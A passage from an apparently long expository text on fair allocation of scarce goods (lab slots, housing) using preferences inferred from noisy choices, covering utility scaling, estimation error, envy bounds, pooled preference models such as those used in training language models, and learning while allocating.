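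The Nash rule avoids the impossibility because it measures each person's utility from a fixed zero. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Tsui and Weymark, 1997) proves that if each person's utility has a fixed zero but its own unit, and no utility is negative, then any continuous ranking of allocations that respects unanimity must multiply people's utilities together, each raised to some power. Equal powers give the Nash rule. If utilities can also be negative, the only such rankings follow a single person's utility. The Nash rule is therefore unsuitable where an allocation might leave people below their zero, for example by assigning them compulsory night shifts.

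### What counts as nothing

Ben's choices between X and Y depend only on the difference in utility, so they don't determine his zero point. If the agency sets it wrongly, he can end up with nothing. For example, if the agency gave him utilities of 102 for X, 100 for Y and 96 for nothing, the Nash rule would give Ana both goods, because the product of their utilities would be $10 \times 96 = 960$, compared with $8 \times 100 = 800$ if Ben got Y.

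An agency can locate the zero on a family's utility scale only by observing choices where the family could opt to get nothing, or by assuming how much getting nothing is worth to them. If a family turns down a flat and stays on the waiting list, this suggests that they value the flat less than their present home and the chance of a later offer. But one family's present home is a relative's spare room and another's is a hostel, so zero utility represents quite different situations for the two families.

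### Careful and careless people

The agency's assumption about choice noise sets the unit. Ben prefers X to Y by 2, and with $s=1$ he picks X 88% of the time. Imagine someone with the same utilities but half the noise. With $s=0.5$, this careful Ben picks X with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2/0.5}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 0.98.$$

An agency that assumes everyone has $s=1$ concludes that the difference is 4. When offered all of Y or two thirds of X, both men choose each option half the time, however noisy their choices are, so the agency infers that Y is worth two thirds as much as X. It therefore assigns the careful Ben utilities of 12 for X and 8 for Y, and under the sum rule he gets everything.

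A careless Ben with $s=3$ picks X only 66% of the time. The agency gives him utilities of 2 and 1.33, and the sum rule gives him nothing. The maximin rule makes the opposite mistake. It gives the careless man two thirds of X and all of Y, because he seems to get so little from them, and gives the careful man only Y. All either man has done is choose more or less consistently. More data won't help, because a longer record only gives more precise estimates of the same percentages.

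The method that Liu and colleagues use to separate noise from utility doesn't help here, because it assumes that everyone shares one utility function.

People may choose inconsistently because they are tired, new to the laboratory, or reading the form in a second language. None of this makes a slot less valuable to them, so an agency that infers preferences from noisy choices should not feed the estimates directly into the sum rule or the maximin rule.

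### The sceptics

The economist William Stanley Jevons saw the problem in 1871, in a passage that *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability* (Narens and Luce, 1983) quotes. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, and that nobody could ever discover the difference if it were the same in all directions. "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind", he concluded. His factor of a thousand plays the same role as the $k$ by which the agency could multiply Ben's utilities without contradicting any of Ben's choices.

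According to *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009), Lionel Robbins concluded in the 1930s that economists should recommend only policy changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off, and leave the rest to politics. This rule doesn't help a housing agency choose between two families who want the same flat. But it does make clear that somebody is responsible for that choice, which an official could otherwise present as the output of a calculation.

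Few people act on the sceptical view. Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, points out that economists who reject comparisons between people in theory often accept progressive taxation and national insurance in practice. The economist Ian Little replied to the sceptics that we judge minds by behaviour all the time. He argued that if a man looks and acts miserable for years, and all his friends agree that he is, it would be nonsense to say he might secretly be the happiest of men. Ng (1997), in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, thinks modern economists are strongly biased against such comparisons.

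Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Narens and Luce show that a couple can increasingly agree about which of them wants something more without either learning how strong the other's feelings are. One partner adopts a model of the other's utility that ranks the options correctly but uses an arbitrary scale, and announces the resulting comparisons. The other accepts them and adjusts to match. They now agree completely, but a different initial scale would have led to a different agreement. Similarly, housing officers who always agree about which family needs a flat more may have learned the same office convention.

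Little's argument seems right about extreme cases, and Jevons's about small differences. We can see that a family in a hostel is worse off than one in a comfortable house without a theory of other minds. But the allocation the sum rule selects can depend on whether Ben's scale factor is 1.3 or 1.4, and we couldn't determine which is correct by ordinary observation of his behaviour.

### Harsanyi's theorem

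The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, based on choices between lotteries. Suppose each agent values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the agency does the same with a utility function of its own. Suppose also that whenever every agent considers one lottery at least as good as another, the agency does too. Then, under mild conditions, the agency's utility must be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities:

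$$W = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

The result is striking because its assumptions don't mention adding anything up, but it doesn't determine the weights. A weight of 1 on Ben's utilities of 6 and 4 has the same effect as a weight of 1/2 on 12 and 8, so a promise to weight everyone equally has no definite meaning until the agency has chosen a unit for each person's utility. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, stress that economists routinely average utilities across a population and cite Harsanyi in support, although the theorem allows weights unrelated to the number of people of each kind. Harsanyi thought the weights could have an objective basis if we knew enough about the individuals, and would otherwise depend on value judgements.

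Lotteries can help an agency keep the noise in people's choices out of its utility estimates. If Ben is indifferent between Y for certain and a two-thirds chance of X, then Y is worth two thirds as much as X to him. But this only compares Ben's utilities with one another. It also mixes his attitude to risk with how much he wants the goods, so a cautious person and a risk-taker with similar needs would be assigned different utilities.

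Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a weighted sum does not account for the fairness of the procedure. If two families each value a flat at 1, most people would think it fairer to toss a coin for it than to give it to the first family, but both options produce an expected total of 1, so the sum rule ranks them equally.

### Equal totals, equal ranges and money

The simplest way to choose a unit is to scale everyone's utilities to the same total. Ana's and Ben's original numbers already add up to 10 each, and every Spliddit user distributes 1,000 points. Scaling gives everyone the same say and removes the error caused by noise in people's choices. Ben's inferred utilities become 6 and 4 again, whether he chose carefully (12 and 8) or carelessly (2 and 1.33).

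However, the result depends on which machines are on the list. Suppose there is a third machine, Z, worth 20 to Ben and nothing to Ana. Ben's utilities of 6, 4 and 20 add up to 30, so the agency divides them by 3, and the sum rule gives Z to Ben and both other machines to Ana. If Z then breaks down and the agency doesn't recalculate, Ben gets nothing. Scaling also gives a person with a mild interest in the machines as much weight as one whose career depends on them.

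A common alternative gives everyone's utility the same range, from their worst option to their best. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey illustrate what this assumes with two equally large groups choosing between policies *a* and *b*. In the first group, 90% prefer *a*, and in the second, 70% prefer *b*. If everyone gains or loses 1 from choosing *a* instead of *b*, the groups' average gains are 0.8 and −0.4, so *a* wins. But if people in the second group care three times as much, their average becomes −1.2, and *b* wins. People make the same choices in both cases. They argue that the agency can impose a range from −1 to 1, but can't then claim to be maximising average utility in any meaningful sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that equal ranges also put someone satisfied by cheap food on the same level as someone satisfied only by caviar.

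Inferred utilities can be expressed in money, a unit people already use to compare things. Suppose one research group chooses machines X and Y equally often when X costs £100 more, and another does so when X costs £400 more. X's advantage is then worth £100 to the first group and £400 to the second. Choice noise doesn't distort these figures, because any group, however consistent, splits its choices evenly when it finds the two options equally good.

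But the second group may simply have a larger grant. Pivato observes that using money as a proxy for utility favours the rich, for whom extra money usually matters less. An agency can correct for this by giving more weight to each pound a poor group would pay. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey explain that in the simplest case, where utility rises in proportion to money, giving a poorer group twice the weight of a richer one means the agency would take up to £2 from the richer group to give £1 to the poorer. Choosing the weights requires an interpersonal comparison that can't be inferred from people's choices. The advantage is that people can see the weights and argue about them.

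Where there are no prices, researchers can measure value in waiting time or travel distance, but this favours people with time to spare. A study that adds up applicants' gains from public housing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, also has to assume some common scale.

### Just-noticeable differences

In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest perceivable increase in pleasure as a unit for comparing people's utilities. "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable", he wrote. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018), Argenziano and Gilboa develop this idea into a theory that uses only data on choices.

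One approach starts from the fact that people can't detect very small differences. People can't tell a cup of coffee with no sugar from one with a single grain, or one grain from two, but they can tell no sugar from a spoonful. Agent $i$ therefore shows a preference for one share over another only if their utilities differ by more than a threshold $\delta_i$, the *just-noticeable difference*. Multiplying the agent's utilities by 10 also multiplies the threshold by 10, so the number of noticeable steps between two shares doesn't depend on the scale.

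Their main assumption concerns changes that affect one person's share and leave everyone else's exactly as it was. The agency should prefer the change if and only if that person does. If Ben can't notice a change, the agency should treat it as negligible, and if he can, the agency should count it. The smallest change that counts for the agency is therefore the smallest one Ben notices, and the same goes for Ana. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that, for allocations whole steps apart, the agency must then maximise

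$$\sum_i \frac{u_i}{\delta_i},$$

so that one noticeable step counts equally whoever takes it.

This assumption fits some common judgements. A disabled driver notices every hundred metres between the parking space and the door, while others may not, so the disabled driver should get the nearer space. An extra dollar is very noticeable to someone who is starving, but not to someone who spends $500 a day. The assumption also avoids a flaw that Argenziano and Gilboa find in an earlier derivation by Ng, which implies that society should approve of taking a cent from someone who won't notice the loss and giving it to someone who will notice the gain.

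Wine is a harder case. A connoisseur perceives more steps between a fine bottle and an ordinary one than a novice does, so the connoisseur gets the fine bottle, which may reward them for having been rich enough to develop a palate. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that tastes can change. If the novice would learn to appreciate good wine by drinking it, also counting the steps they would perceive later could justify giving them some now. This helps only people who can learn, and only if the agency plans far enough ahead.

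Inferred preferences raise a more serious difficulty. Psychologists usually call a difference noticeable if people detect it 75% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, an agent picks the better option 75% of the time when the utility difference is $s\ln 3$, or about $1.1s$. The just-noticeable difference is therefore proportional to the choice noise. Ben's preference for X is 1.8 just-noticeable steps, and the careful Ben's is 3.6. An agency that assumes equal noise has adopted Edgeworth's principle, probably without realising it.

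The principle is plausible when noise in people's choices reflects how keenly they feel a difference, as with the walk from the car park. It is much less plausible for booking forms, where noise can also reflect inexperience. A group that has used both machines for years will choose between them consistently, while a new group with more at stake may not, so counting noticeable steps would favour the experienced group.

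### Rough comparisons

Most proposals for a common unit are meant to give more precision than many decisions need. Pivato suggests using only fairly uncontroversial comparisons. For example, if Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are dying of haemorrhagic fever, Zara is better off. If their circumstances are similar, the question of who is better off may have no answer, or none that anyone can find. Pivato's method works in either case. It keeps every scale consistent with the clear comparisons, and ranks one outcome above another only if it is higher on every one of those scales.

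Suppose the agency is confident only that Ben's scale factor $k$ is between 0.8 and 1.25. The sum rule gives X to Ana and Y to Ben for every $k$ from 1/2 to 4/3, so the agency doesn't need a better estimate to apply it. If $k$ could be as high as 2, the rule would still give Y to Ben, but X could go to either of them. Under the maximin rule, Ana's share of X could be anywhere from 63% to 81% when $k$ is between 0.8 and 1.25, so a rough comparison narrows the possible allocations but doesn't determine which one to choose.

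Pivato proves that even weak assumptions about comparability can rule out most of the efficient outcomes, and mentions disaster relief and transfers from the very rich to the very poor as decisions for which such assumptions are enough. Agencies will often face closer cases. When one flat becomes free, the families at the top of the list may well be in similar need. If the method can't rank them, the agency has to use a lottery or the order of application, which seems better than inventing a precise scale. Someone must still justify the range of $k$, though this is easier than justifying a single number.

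### Rules that need no comparison

Another option is to combine people's choices instead of their utilities. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey propose a rule under which the planner's probability of picking each option is the weighted average of the agents' probabilities of picking it. In their example, 90% of one group and 30% of the other prefer *a*, so with equal weights the planner picks *a* 60% of the time. That probability would be the same if the second group cared three times as much. Under equal weights, two families who want the same flat would each have a 50% chance of getting it.

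The rule follows from a version of unanimity: if every agent would pick one option more often than another, the planner should too. The same should hold for more complex statements about probabilities, such as that one option is at least twice as likely to be picked as another. Only weighted averages of the agents' choice probabilities satisfy this condition. As long as every group has some weight, the rule also secures at least a fixed fraction of the highest achievable total utility, however strong each group's preferences are. Maximising total utility on the wrong scale does not guarantee this.

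Choice noise still has a limited influence. The careful Ben picks X 98% of the time instead of 88%, which raises his contribution to the average by a tenth, whereas the sum rule would have given him everything. The drawback is that the planner must be willing to pick *b* 40% of the time, even if *a* really would do more good.

The same reasoning supports judging policies by the median effect instead of the mean. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey apply this to the limits on Japanese car exports to the United States that began in 1981. They measure each household's loss as the amount of money that would make up for the higher prices. Among likely car buyers, the mean loss was about $319, but the median was zero to the nearest dollar because the losses fell on a minority of households. Someone who saw only the mean could conclude that buyers in general suffered.

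Using the median doesn't require knowing how strongly anyone feels, though it still counts an improvement for one person the same as an improvement for another. It can also hide serious harm. If moving the technician to nights slightly helps six research groups and ends the projects of the other four, the median effect is an improvement. An agency could instead use a lower percentile, such as the tenth, or give some groups more weight, but it would have to justify that choice on other grounds.

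The Nash rule also doesn't require comparing utilities between people, and it is easier to apply to individual shares. But it can't respond to need. If two families make the same trade-offs between flats, and each family's present situation counts as zero utility, the rule treats them identically, even if one lives in a hostel and the other with relatives. To favour the family in the hostel, the agency has to compare how well off the two families are, which it can't infer from their choices.

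The agency could do this using facts about people's circumstances, such as where they sleep and whether anyone is ill, and use the preference model only to predict which flat each would prefer. Pivato warns that combining several such facts into one index raises questions very close to the original one, since the agency must decide how to weigh illness against overcrowding and whether the weights should be the same for everyone.

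## What do errors in the inferred preferences do to fairness?

The Nash rule gives Ana five sixths of X. Ben is then indifferent between her share and his own, but only if he values X at 6 and Y at 4. The agency estimated those values from 100 choices, which could just about have come from someone who values X at 6.3 and Y at 3.7. If Ben is that person, he values Ana's share at 5.25 and his own at 4.75, so he envies her. The agency wouldn't notice, because by its estimates nobody envies anyone.

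*Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (Dang, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies how much envy errors in inferred preferences can cause when items are indivisible and utilities are additive. The agency allocates items using its estimates, and an agent's envy is how much more it truly values another agent's share than its own.

### The worst case

Suppose three research groups share the 21 laboratory slots, each slot is worth between 0 and 1 to each group, and no estimate is off by more than 0.1. The agency runs Round-Robin on its estimates, so each group gets seven slots. With perfect estimates, no group could envy another by more than the value of one slot, because Round-Robin is EF1. With imperfect ones, the agency may have overestimated each of a group's own seven slots by 0.1 and underestimated each of another group's seven by 0.1, which adds up to 1.4. In general, with $n$ agents,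 $m$ items worth at most $b$ each, and errors of at most $\varepsilon$, Round-Robin guarantees

$$\text{envy} \le 2\varepsilon\lceil m/n\rceil + b,$$

where $\lceil m/n\rceil$ is $m/n$ rounded up. For the laboratory this is 2.4, about a third of the most that seven slots could be worth.

No other deterministic rule can do much better than Round-Robin. Suppose the agency's estimate is 0.5 for every group and every slot. If it gives each group seven slots, one group may truly value each of its own slots at 0.4 and each of another group's at 0.6, so its envy is 1.4. Dang and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee envy below $2\varepsilon m/n$, so Round-Robin is within about one item of the best possible. A lottery could give every group the same chance of the better share, but the losers would still be envious afterwards.

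### Why equal-sized shares help

Bradley–Terry estimates also leave an agent's zero point undetermined, as in Ben's case, which matters when shares differ in size. Suppose a group values one slot at 3 more than each of three others. If the others are worth 1 each, the group prefers its favourite to all three (4 against 3). If they are worth 5 each, it prefers the three (15 against 8). But if the agency splits the four slots into two pairs, the pair with the favourite is worth 3 more whatever the others are worth.

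Round-Robin produces shares whose sizes differ by at most one item. Removing one item from the envied share therefore leaves it no larger than the envious agent's share, so the unknown overall level of that agent's values can't add to the envy as long as the items are worth having. This lets Dang and colleagues run Round-Robin directly on Bradley–Terry estimates. The part of the envy bound that comes from estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons from each agent, but the allowance of one item remains however many comparisons the agency collects.

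A similar law applies to an agency that wants an allocation without envy. *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods via Noisy Queries* (2026) studies two agents whose values the agency can learn only by asking questions that get noisy answers. Over a wide range of cases, the number of questions needed grows roughly as $m^{2.5}/\Delta^2$, where $m$ is the number of goods and $\Delta$ is the margin by which the best allocation avoids envy. Halving the margin therefore means asking about four times as many questions.

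### When tastes vary

Errors do much less harm when people want different things. Dang and colleagues consider a case where each agent's value for each item is drawn independently from one distribution, and each error is drawn independently from another. The agency applies the sum rule to its estimates, giving each item to the agent with the highest estimate. If there are enough items for each agent, the probability that the result is envy-free under the agents' true values approaches one as the number of items grows.

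This works because an agent on average values the items it wins more than those it loses, even if the estimates are poor. The agent's average advantage grows in proportion to the number of items, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. But drawing everyone's values from the same distribution assumes that the values share a common scale. The errors must also be equally large for everyone, which is rarely true of real records.

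Another of their results holds even when tastes are correlated, as when every group prefers daytime slots, and the errors are as harmful as possible within a fixed limit. The agency first divides the items into fractions so that every agent prefers its own share by a clear margin, then rounds the fractions to whole items at random. The margin and the largest possible total error both grow in proportion to the number of items, so the margin covers the total error if each error is small enough. The method works only if agents' tastes really differ, because two agents with the same tastes can't both prefer their own share. Families on a housing list mostly want the same few flats, so an agency serving them should expect something closer to the worst case.

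Flats also become vacant one at a time, which rules out a Round-Robin over the whole year's supply. For this setting, Dang and colleagues assume that the agency sees only estimates when it allocates an item and learns everyone's true values for it immediately afterwards. Their algorithm keeps a running tally of how far each agent has fallen behind and uses a random draw, weighted towards correcting the imbalance, to assign the next item. With high probability the envy stays below a constant times

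$$\sqrt{n}\,\bigl(\log(mn/\delta) + m\varepsilon\bigr),$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of failure. If the errors are tiny, envy grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Otherwise the term $m\varepsilon$ dominates, and the bound is weaker than Round-Robin's. The assumption is also generous, because a family that moves into a flat may find out what it is worth to them, but the families who didn't get it won't.

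### The selection effect

Suppose ten families would gain equally from a flat, and the agency's estimates of their gains have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the agency gives the flat to the family with the highest estimate, it overestimates that family's gain by about 1.5 on average, which is the expected maximum of ten such errors. This happens even though each estimate is right on average, because the highest estimate tends to have a large positive error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general.

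Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, extends the calculation to families whose true gains differ. If those gains have a standard deviation of 1, the overestimate falls to about 1.1, because a high estimate then partly reflects a high gain. Arbuzov also shows that a more precise estimate can put a family at a disadvantage. If all ten families would gain equally and the agency knows one family's gain exactly, that family gets the flat only when the errors for the other nine are all negative. The chance of this is 1 in 512, instead of 1 in 10.

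The selection effect also hides envy. Suppose two groups value 20 slots identically, and the agency's errors again have a standard deviation of 1. The sum rule gives each slot to the group with the higher estimate, so each group gets about ten. On average, the agency overestimates a group's value for each slot it wins by 0.56 and underestimates its value for each slot it loses by 0.56. Each group therefore appears to prefer its own share by about 11 in the agency's estimates, even though it values both shares equally. To check whether its allocation is fair, an agency should use comparisons that it did not use to make the allocation.

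### Unequal data

The errors are usually larger for some people than for others. Suppose a housing agency measures everyone's gains in a common unit and gives priority to applicants who would gain more than 6.5 from a move. Residents and newcomers have the same distribution of true gains, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so 6.7% of each group should qualify. The agency has long records for residents, and its errors for them have a variance of 0.25, compared with 4 for newcomers.

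If the agency uses its raw estimates, 9% of residents and 25% of newcomers score above 6.5. Most of these newcomers get a place because the agency overestimated their gains, and their true gains average only 5.6.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian estimates as the cure for the selection effect. Like estimates that borrow strength from similar people, these move an unreliable raw estimate further towards the average:

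$$\text{cautious estimate} = 5 + \lambda\,(\text{raw estimate} - 5), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{variance of true gains}}{\text{variance of true gains} + \text{error variance}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is 0.8 for residents and 0.2 for newcomers. A resident therefore needs a raw estimate of 6.9 to qualify, and a newcomer needs 12.5. About 4.7% of residents qualify, but only 0.04% of newcomers do. Among people whose true gain is 8, a resident has a 98.8% chance of qualifying and a newcomer has a 1.2% chance.

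The cautious estimates are sound predictions. Newcomers with a cautious estimate of 5.5 do gain 5.5 on average, and an agency that wants the highest total gain can't do better with the data it has. But newcomers in great need lose out because the agency knows too little about them.

The agency could instead take the same proportion of each group. The table shows what happens if the groups are equally large and there are flats for 10% of all applicants.

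| How the agency chooses | Residents housed | Newcomers housed | Average true gain of those housed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimates | 2.9% | 17.1% | 5.86 |
| Highest cautious estimates | 17.1% | 2.9% | 6.28 |
| Top 10% of each group | 10% | 10% | 6.18 |
| Perfect information | 10% | 10% | 6.75 |

Selecting equal proportions of each group does much better than selecting on raw estimates and only slightly worse than selecting on cautious ones. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves that whenever two groups have the same normal distribution of true quality but unequal errors, equal proportions give a higher average quality among those selected than raw estimates do. The agency can use equal proportions without estimating its error variances, which is hard to do, but it needs to know that the groups' true gains are alike.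 If newcomers really needed housing more, equal proportions would shortchange them.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found unequal errors in American mortgage lending. They linked the credit records of 50 million people to property and demographic data and estimated that the noise in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others, compared with 4 times in the housing example. Fitting separate models for each group, or giving minority applicants more weight, left most of the gap in noise, because many minority applicants had short or sparse credit histories. In a simulation of the market, making the scores equally precise for both groups cut the gaps in approval rates and in misallocated credit by about half.

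Credit scores predict default, not preferences, but an agency that relies on past choices faces the same difficulty. Blattner and Nelson also describe a feedback loop in which people who couldn't borrow have little history to show the next lender. The agency faces this loop too, because a research group that never got a daytime slot has no record of what it would do with one.

### One model for many people

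An agency with little data on each person may pool everyone's choices and fit one preference model to them. Most research on the effects of pooling concerns training language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a company shows many people pairs of answers, fits a single Bradley–Terry model to their pooled comparisons, and trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

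*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a simple case in which the pooled model is badly wrong. To apply it to the laboratory, suppose that seven groups in ten would gain 1 from moving the technician to nights and three in ten would lose 10. The average effect is a loss of 2.3. With choice noise of 1, each of the seven votes for the move 73% of the time and the other three almost never do, so 51% of the pooled votes are in favour and the fitted model gives the move a small positive utility. That utility would still be positive if the three groups lost 100 each, because their chance of voting for the move can't fall below zero. The paper shows that a pooled fit gives people less weight the more predictable their choices are, so strong preferences count for less than they should.

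Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trace the problem to *hidden context*, anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the data. They imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so training on all users' pooled comparisons leads the chatbot to mention the grants less. This slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money. Siththaranjan et al. prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their average chance of beating the others, a voting rule known as the *Borda count*. In general, no method can even rank the options by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are. A pooled model does rank them correctly if the hidden differences between people have the same distribution for every option.

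This problem carries over to allocation because it arises in the inference, before anyone decides how to use the result. A housing agency that doesn't record who uses a wheelchair will predict that everyone places the same modest value on a step-free flat. Unlike the companies, agencies usually know who made each choice, so they can fit a separate model to anyone with a long record, but this doesn't protect people with short records.

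Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a spread of utilities for each option instead of a single number. When they mixed comparisons of answers by helpfulness with comparisons by harmlessness, the share of variation the model could explain fell to 0.53, from 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate sets. An agency could treat a low share as a sign that something it hasn't recorded matters. Aouad and colleagues propose another remedy, using only which option wins each comparison overall and ignoring the size of the majority. In simulations, this cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. However, it relies on preferences being spread symmetrically around the average, and it would still move the technician to nights.

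### Distortion

*Distortion* measures how much welfare an agency can lose because of such gaps in its information. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that average utility may be only half of what was achievable.

If an agency knows only how each person ranks $m$ options, its distortion grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$, even if it scales everyone's utilities alike and uses lotteries. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that choice noise makes the problem milder. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume equal noise, written as $\beta = 1/s$. When each person makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

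$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

even with data from an unlimited number of people. For $\beta = 1$, this is 1.08. For $\beta = 5$, it is 2.5, so people may get only 40% of the best average. The bound gets worse as people choose more consistently, for the same reason that the agency couldn't measure Ana's preference when she always took X.

When $\beta$ is large, the standard way of training language models has a distortion of at least about $\beta$, twice the lowest possible. Companies also keep the trained model close to the original, and under this constraint the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Nash learning from human feedback, which is unrelated to the Nash rule, achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without this constraint. It chooses a lottery over answers that no other lottery would beat in a vote.

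A method can do well on average and still serve one group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the bound to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. Their method maintains a lottery for each group and gives each user a mixture of the lotteries for the groups that user belongs to. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-served of six groups, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with a single lottery for everyone. A uniform lottery, which ignores the comparisons and picks a coffee at random, scored 1.12, so the worst-served group did worse under Nash learning than under random choice. They chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, so groups chosen without seeing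 the ratings might benefit less.

The limits on what comparisons reveal apply to any agency that pools them, but these guarantees don't carry over to scarce goods. A chatbot can give every user the answer that suits them, whereas an agency that gives one group the best flats can't also give them to another. Brodkey and colleagues compare each group's outcome with the best it could get if it were the only group served, and no allocation of scarce flats can bring every group close to that. Their method also can't protect groups that nobody thought to list.

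### Allowing for error in the rule

An agency that knows how large its errors may be can look for an allocation that is fair for every possible error within those limits. Suppose Ana's and Ben's utilities each add up to 10, and the agency estimates that X is worth 8 to Ana and 6 to Ben, but each estimate may be off by 1 in either direction. X is then worth at least 7 to Ana and at most 7 to Ben. If Ana gets five sevenths of X and Ben gets everything else, neither envies the other, because her share is worth at least 5 to her, half of her total, and at most 5 to him. On the original estimates, their combined utility is only 0.24 lower than the 11.67 they would get under the Nash rule.

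If the errors can be as large as 2, Ana may value X at only 6 while Ben values it at 8. The agency can no longer be sure which of them cares more about X, so the equal split is the only allocation certain to prevent envy. When estimates are poor, guaranteeing no envy therefore means giving up much of the gain from matching resources to preferences, and an agency may prefer to accept a small chance of envy.

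Combining several preference models reduces the errors only if the models make different mistakes. Arbuzov calculates that averaging twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 removes about as much bias as averaging 1.1 independent ones. Models that an agency trains on the same booking log may have biases that are just as correlated.

Many errors don't change the allocation, such as when the agency overestimates how much a group wants a slot that it would have got anyway. *Mechanism-Informed Learning for Fair Division* (Maruo, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a preference model partly on the fairness of the resulting allocation. During training, the model fills in missing preferences, a division rule allocates by the completed preferences, and the training penalises both the prediction errors and the envy that people would feel given their true preferences. This requires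 a rule whose output changes smoothly with the estimates, but Round-Robin's allocation jumps when someone's favourite item changes. *Mechanism-Informed Learning* therefore uses smooth approximations of such rules during training, as *Learning Fair and Preferable Allocations through Neural Network* (2024) had already done for Round-Robin. The agency then uses the exact rule for the real allocation.

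Maruo and colleagues tested this on 33 household chores that 2,000 people in Japan had rated for unpleasantness and time. They hid most of each person's ratings and divided the chores between pairs of people. The table shows the average envy under the Adjusted Winner procedure when they trained the models on 1,000 pairs. Envy is expressed as a percentage of a person's total burden from all the chores.

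| How the missing ratings are filled in | 70% hidden | 90% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the person's other ratings | 0.25% | 0.69% |
| Model trained to predict ratings | 0.11% | 0.40% |
| Model trained on fairness as well | 0.08% | 0.35% |

Most of the improvement came from using a model at all. Training it on fairness reduced envy by a further quarter when 70% of the ratings were missing and by an eighth when 90% were. The extra gain was even smaller with Round-Robin. Even the crudest method left very little envy, because 33 small chores are easy to balance between two people. A few large items would be a harder test. The method also needs a sample of similar people whose preferences are completely known. Researchers can survey people about chores, but a housing agency can't ask anyone to rate every flat in a city.

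## Can an agency learn preferences while it is allocating?

The agency can't tell from past bookings what a night on the new microscope is worth to a research group that has never used it. It could give the group a night and ask afterwards. Bhattacharya, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Fair and Stable Online Allocations*, mention food banks, disaster aid and job matching as other cases where people can judge what they got only after using it. But the trial uses up a night, and if that night turns out to be useless to the group, another group that needed it has gone without.

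### Regret

The usual measure of what such learning costs is *regret*, the shortfall from the allocation that the agency would have chosen with full knowledge, added up over all rounds. For the maximin rule, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\max_A \min_i u_i(A_i) - \min_i u_i(A_i^t)\Bigr),$$

where $A^t$ is the allocation in round $t$.

Suppose Ana and Ben share their two machines every week. The maximin rule would give each of them 5.71, but an agency that doesn't know their preferences may stick to the equal split, which gives each of them 5. Its total regret then grows by 0.71 every week. If it instead spends four weeks on trials that leave the worse-off person with 3, and then knows enough to use the maximin allocation, its total regret stays at about 11. From the sixteenth week, that is less than the total regret under the equal split.

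It is hard for an agency to know when to stop testing. It may give up on a good machine after one unlucky night if it always uses what looks best so far, but it never benefits from what it has learned if it keeps testing. Researchers therefore look for methods whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

### One complaint at a time

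Liu and colleagues count the rounds an agency needs to reach an EF1 timetable when it hears at most one complaint about each proposal. A complaint names one group and a second group that the first envies by more than EF1 allows. They assume that the agency hears the least helpful complaint when several are justified.

If the agency responds to each complaint by giving the complaining group one of the other group's slots, the process can go on forever. In an example from Liu and colleagues, adapted here to slots, one group values Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday at 1, 5 and 2, and another values them at 5, 1 and 2. The agency gives the first group Monday and Wednesday, and the second group Tuesday. The second group complains, because its share is worth 1 to it and the other share would be worth 2 even without Monday. If the agency hands over Wednesday, the first group has only Monday, worth 1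 to it, and complains for the same reason. Handing Wednesday back restores the original timetable. Exchanging Monday and Tuesday would satisfy both groups, but moving Wednesday back and forth never produces that exchange. Liu and colleagues also found a case with six agents and twelve items in which the process cycles even if the agency swaps whole shares after a repeat.

The agency can do better by remembering what the complaints imply. They imply that the second group values both Monday and Wednesday more than Tuesday, and that the first group values both Tuesday and Wednesday more than Monday. Running Round-Robin on any values that fit these facts gives an EF1 timetable.

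For additive values, the general method is as follows:

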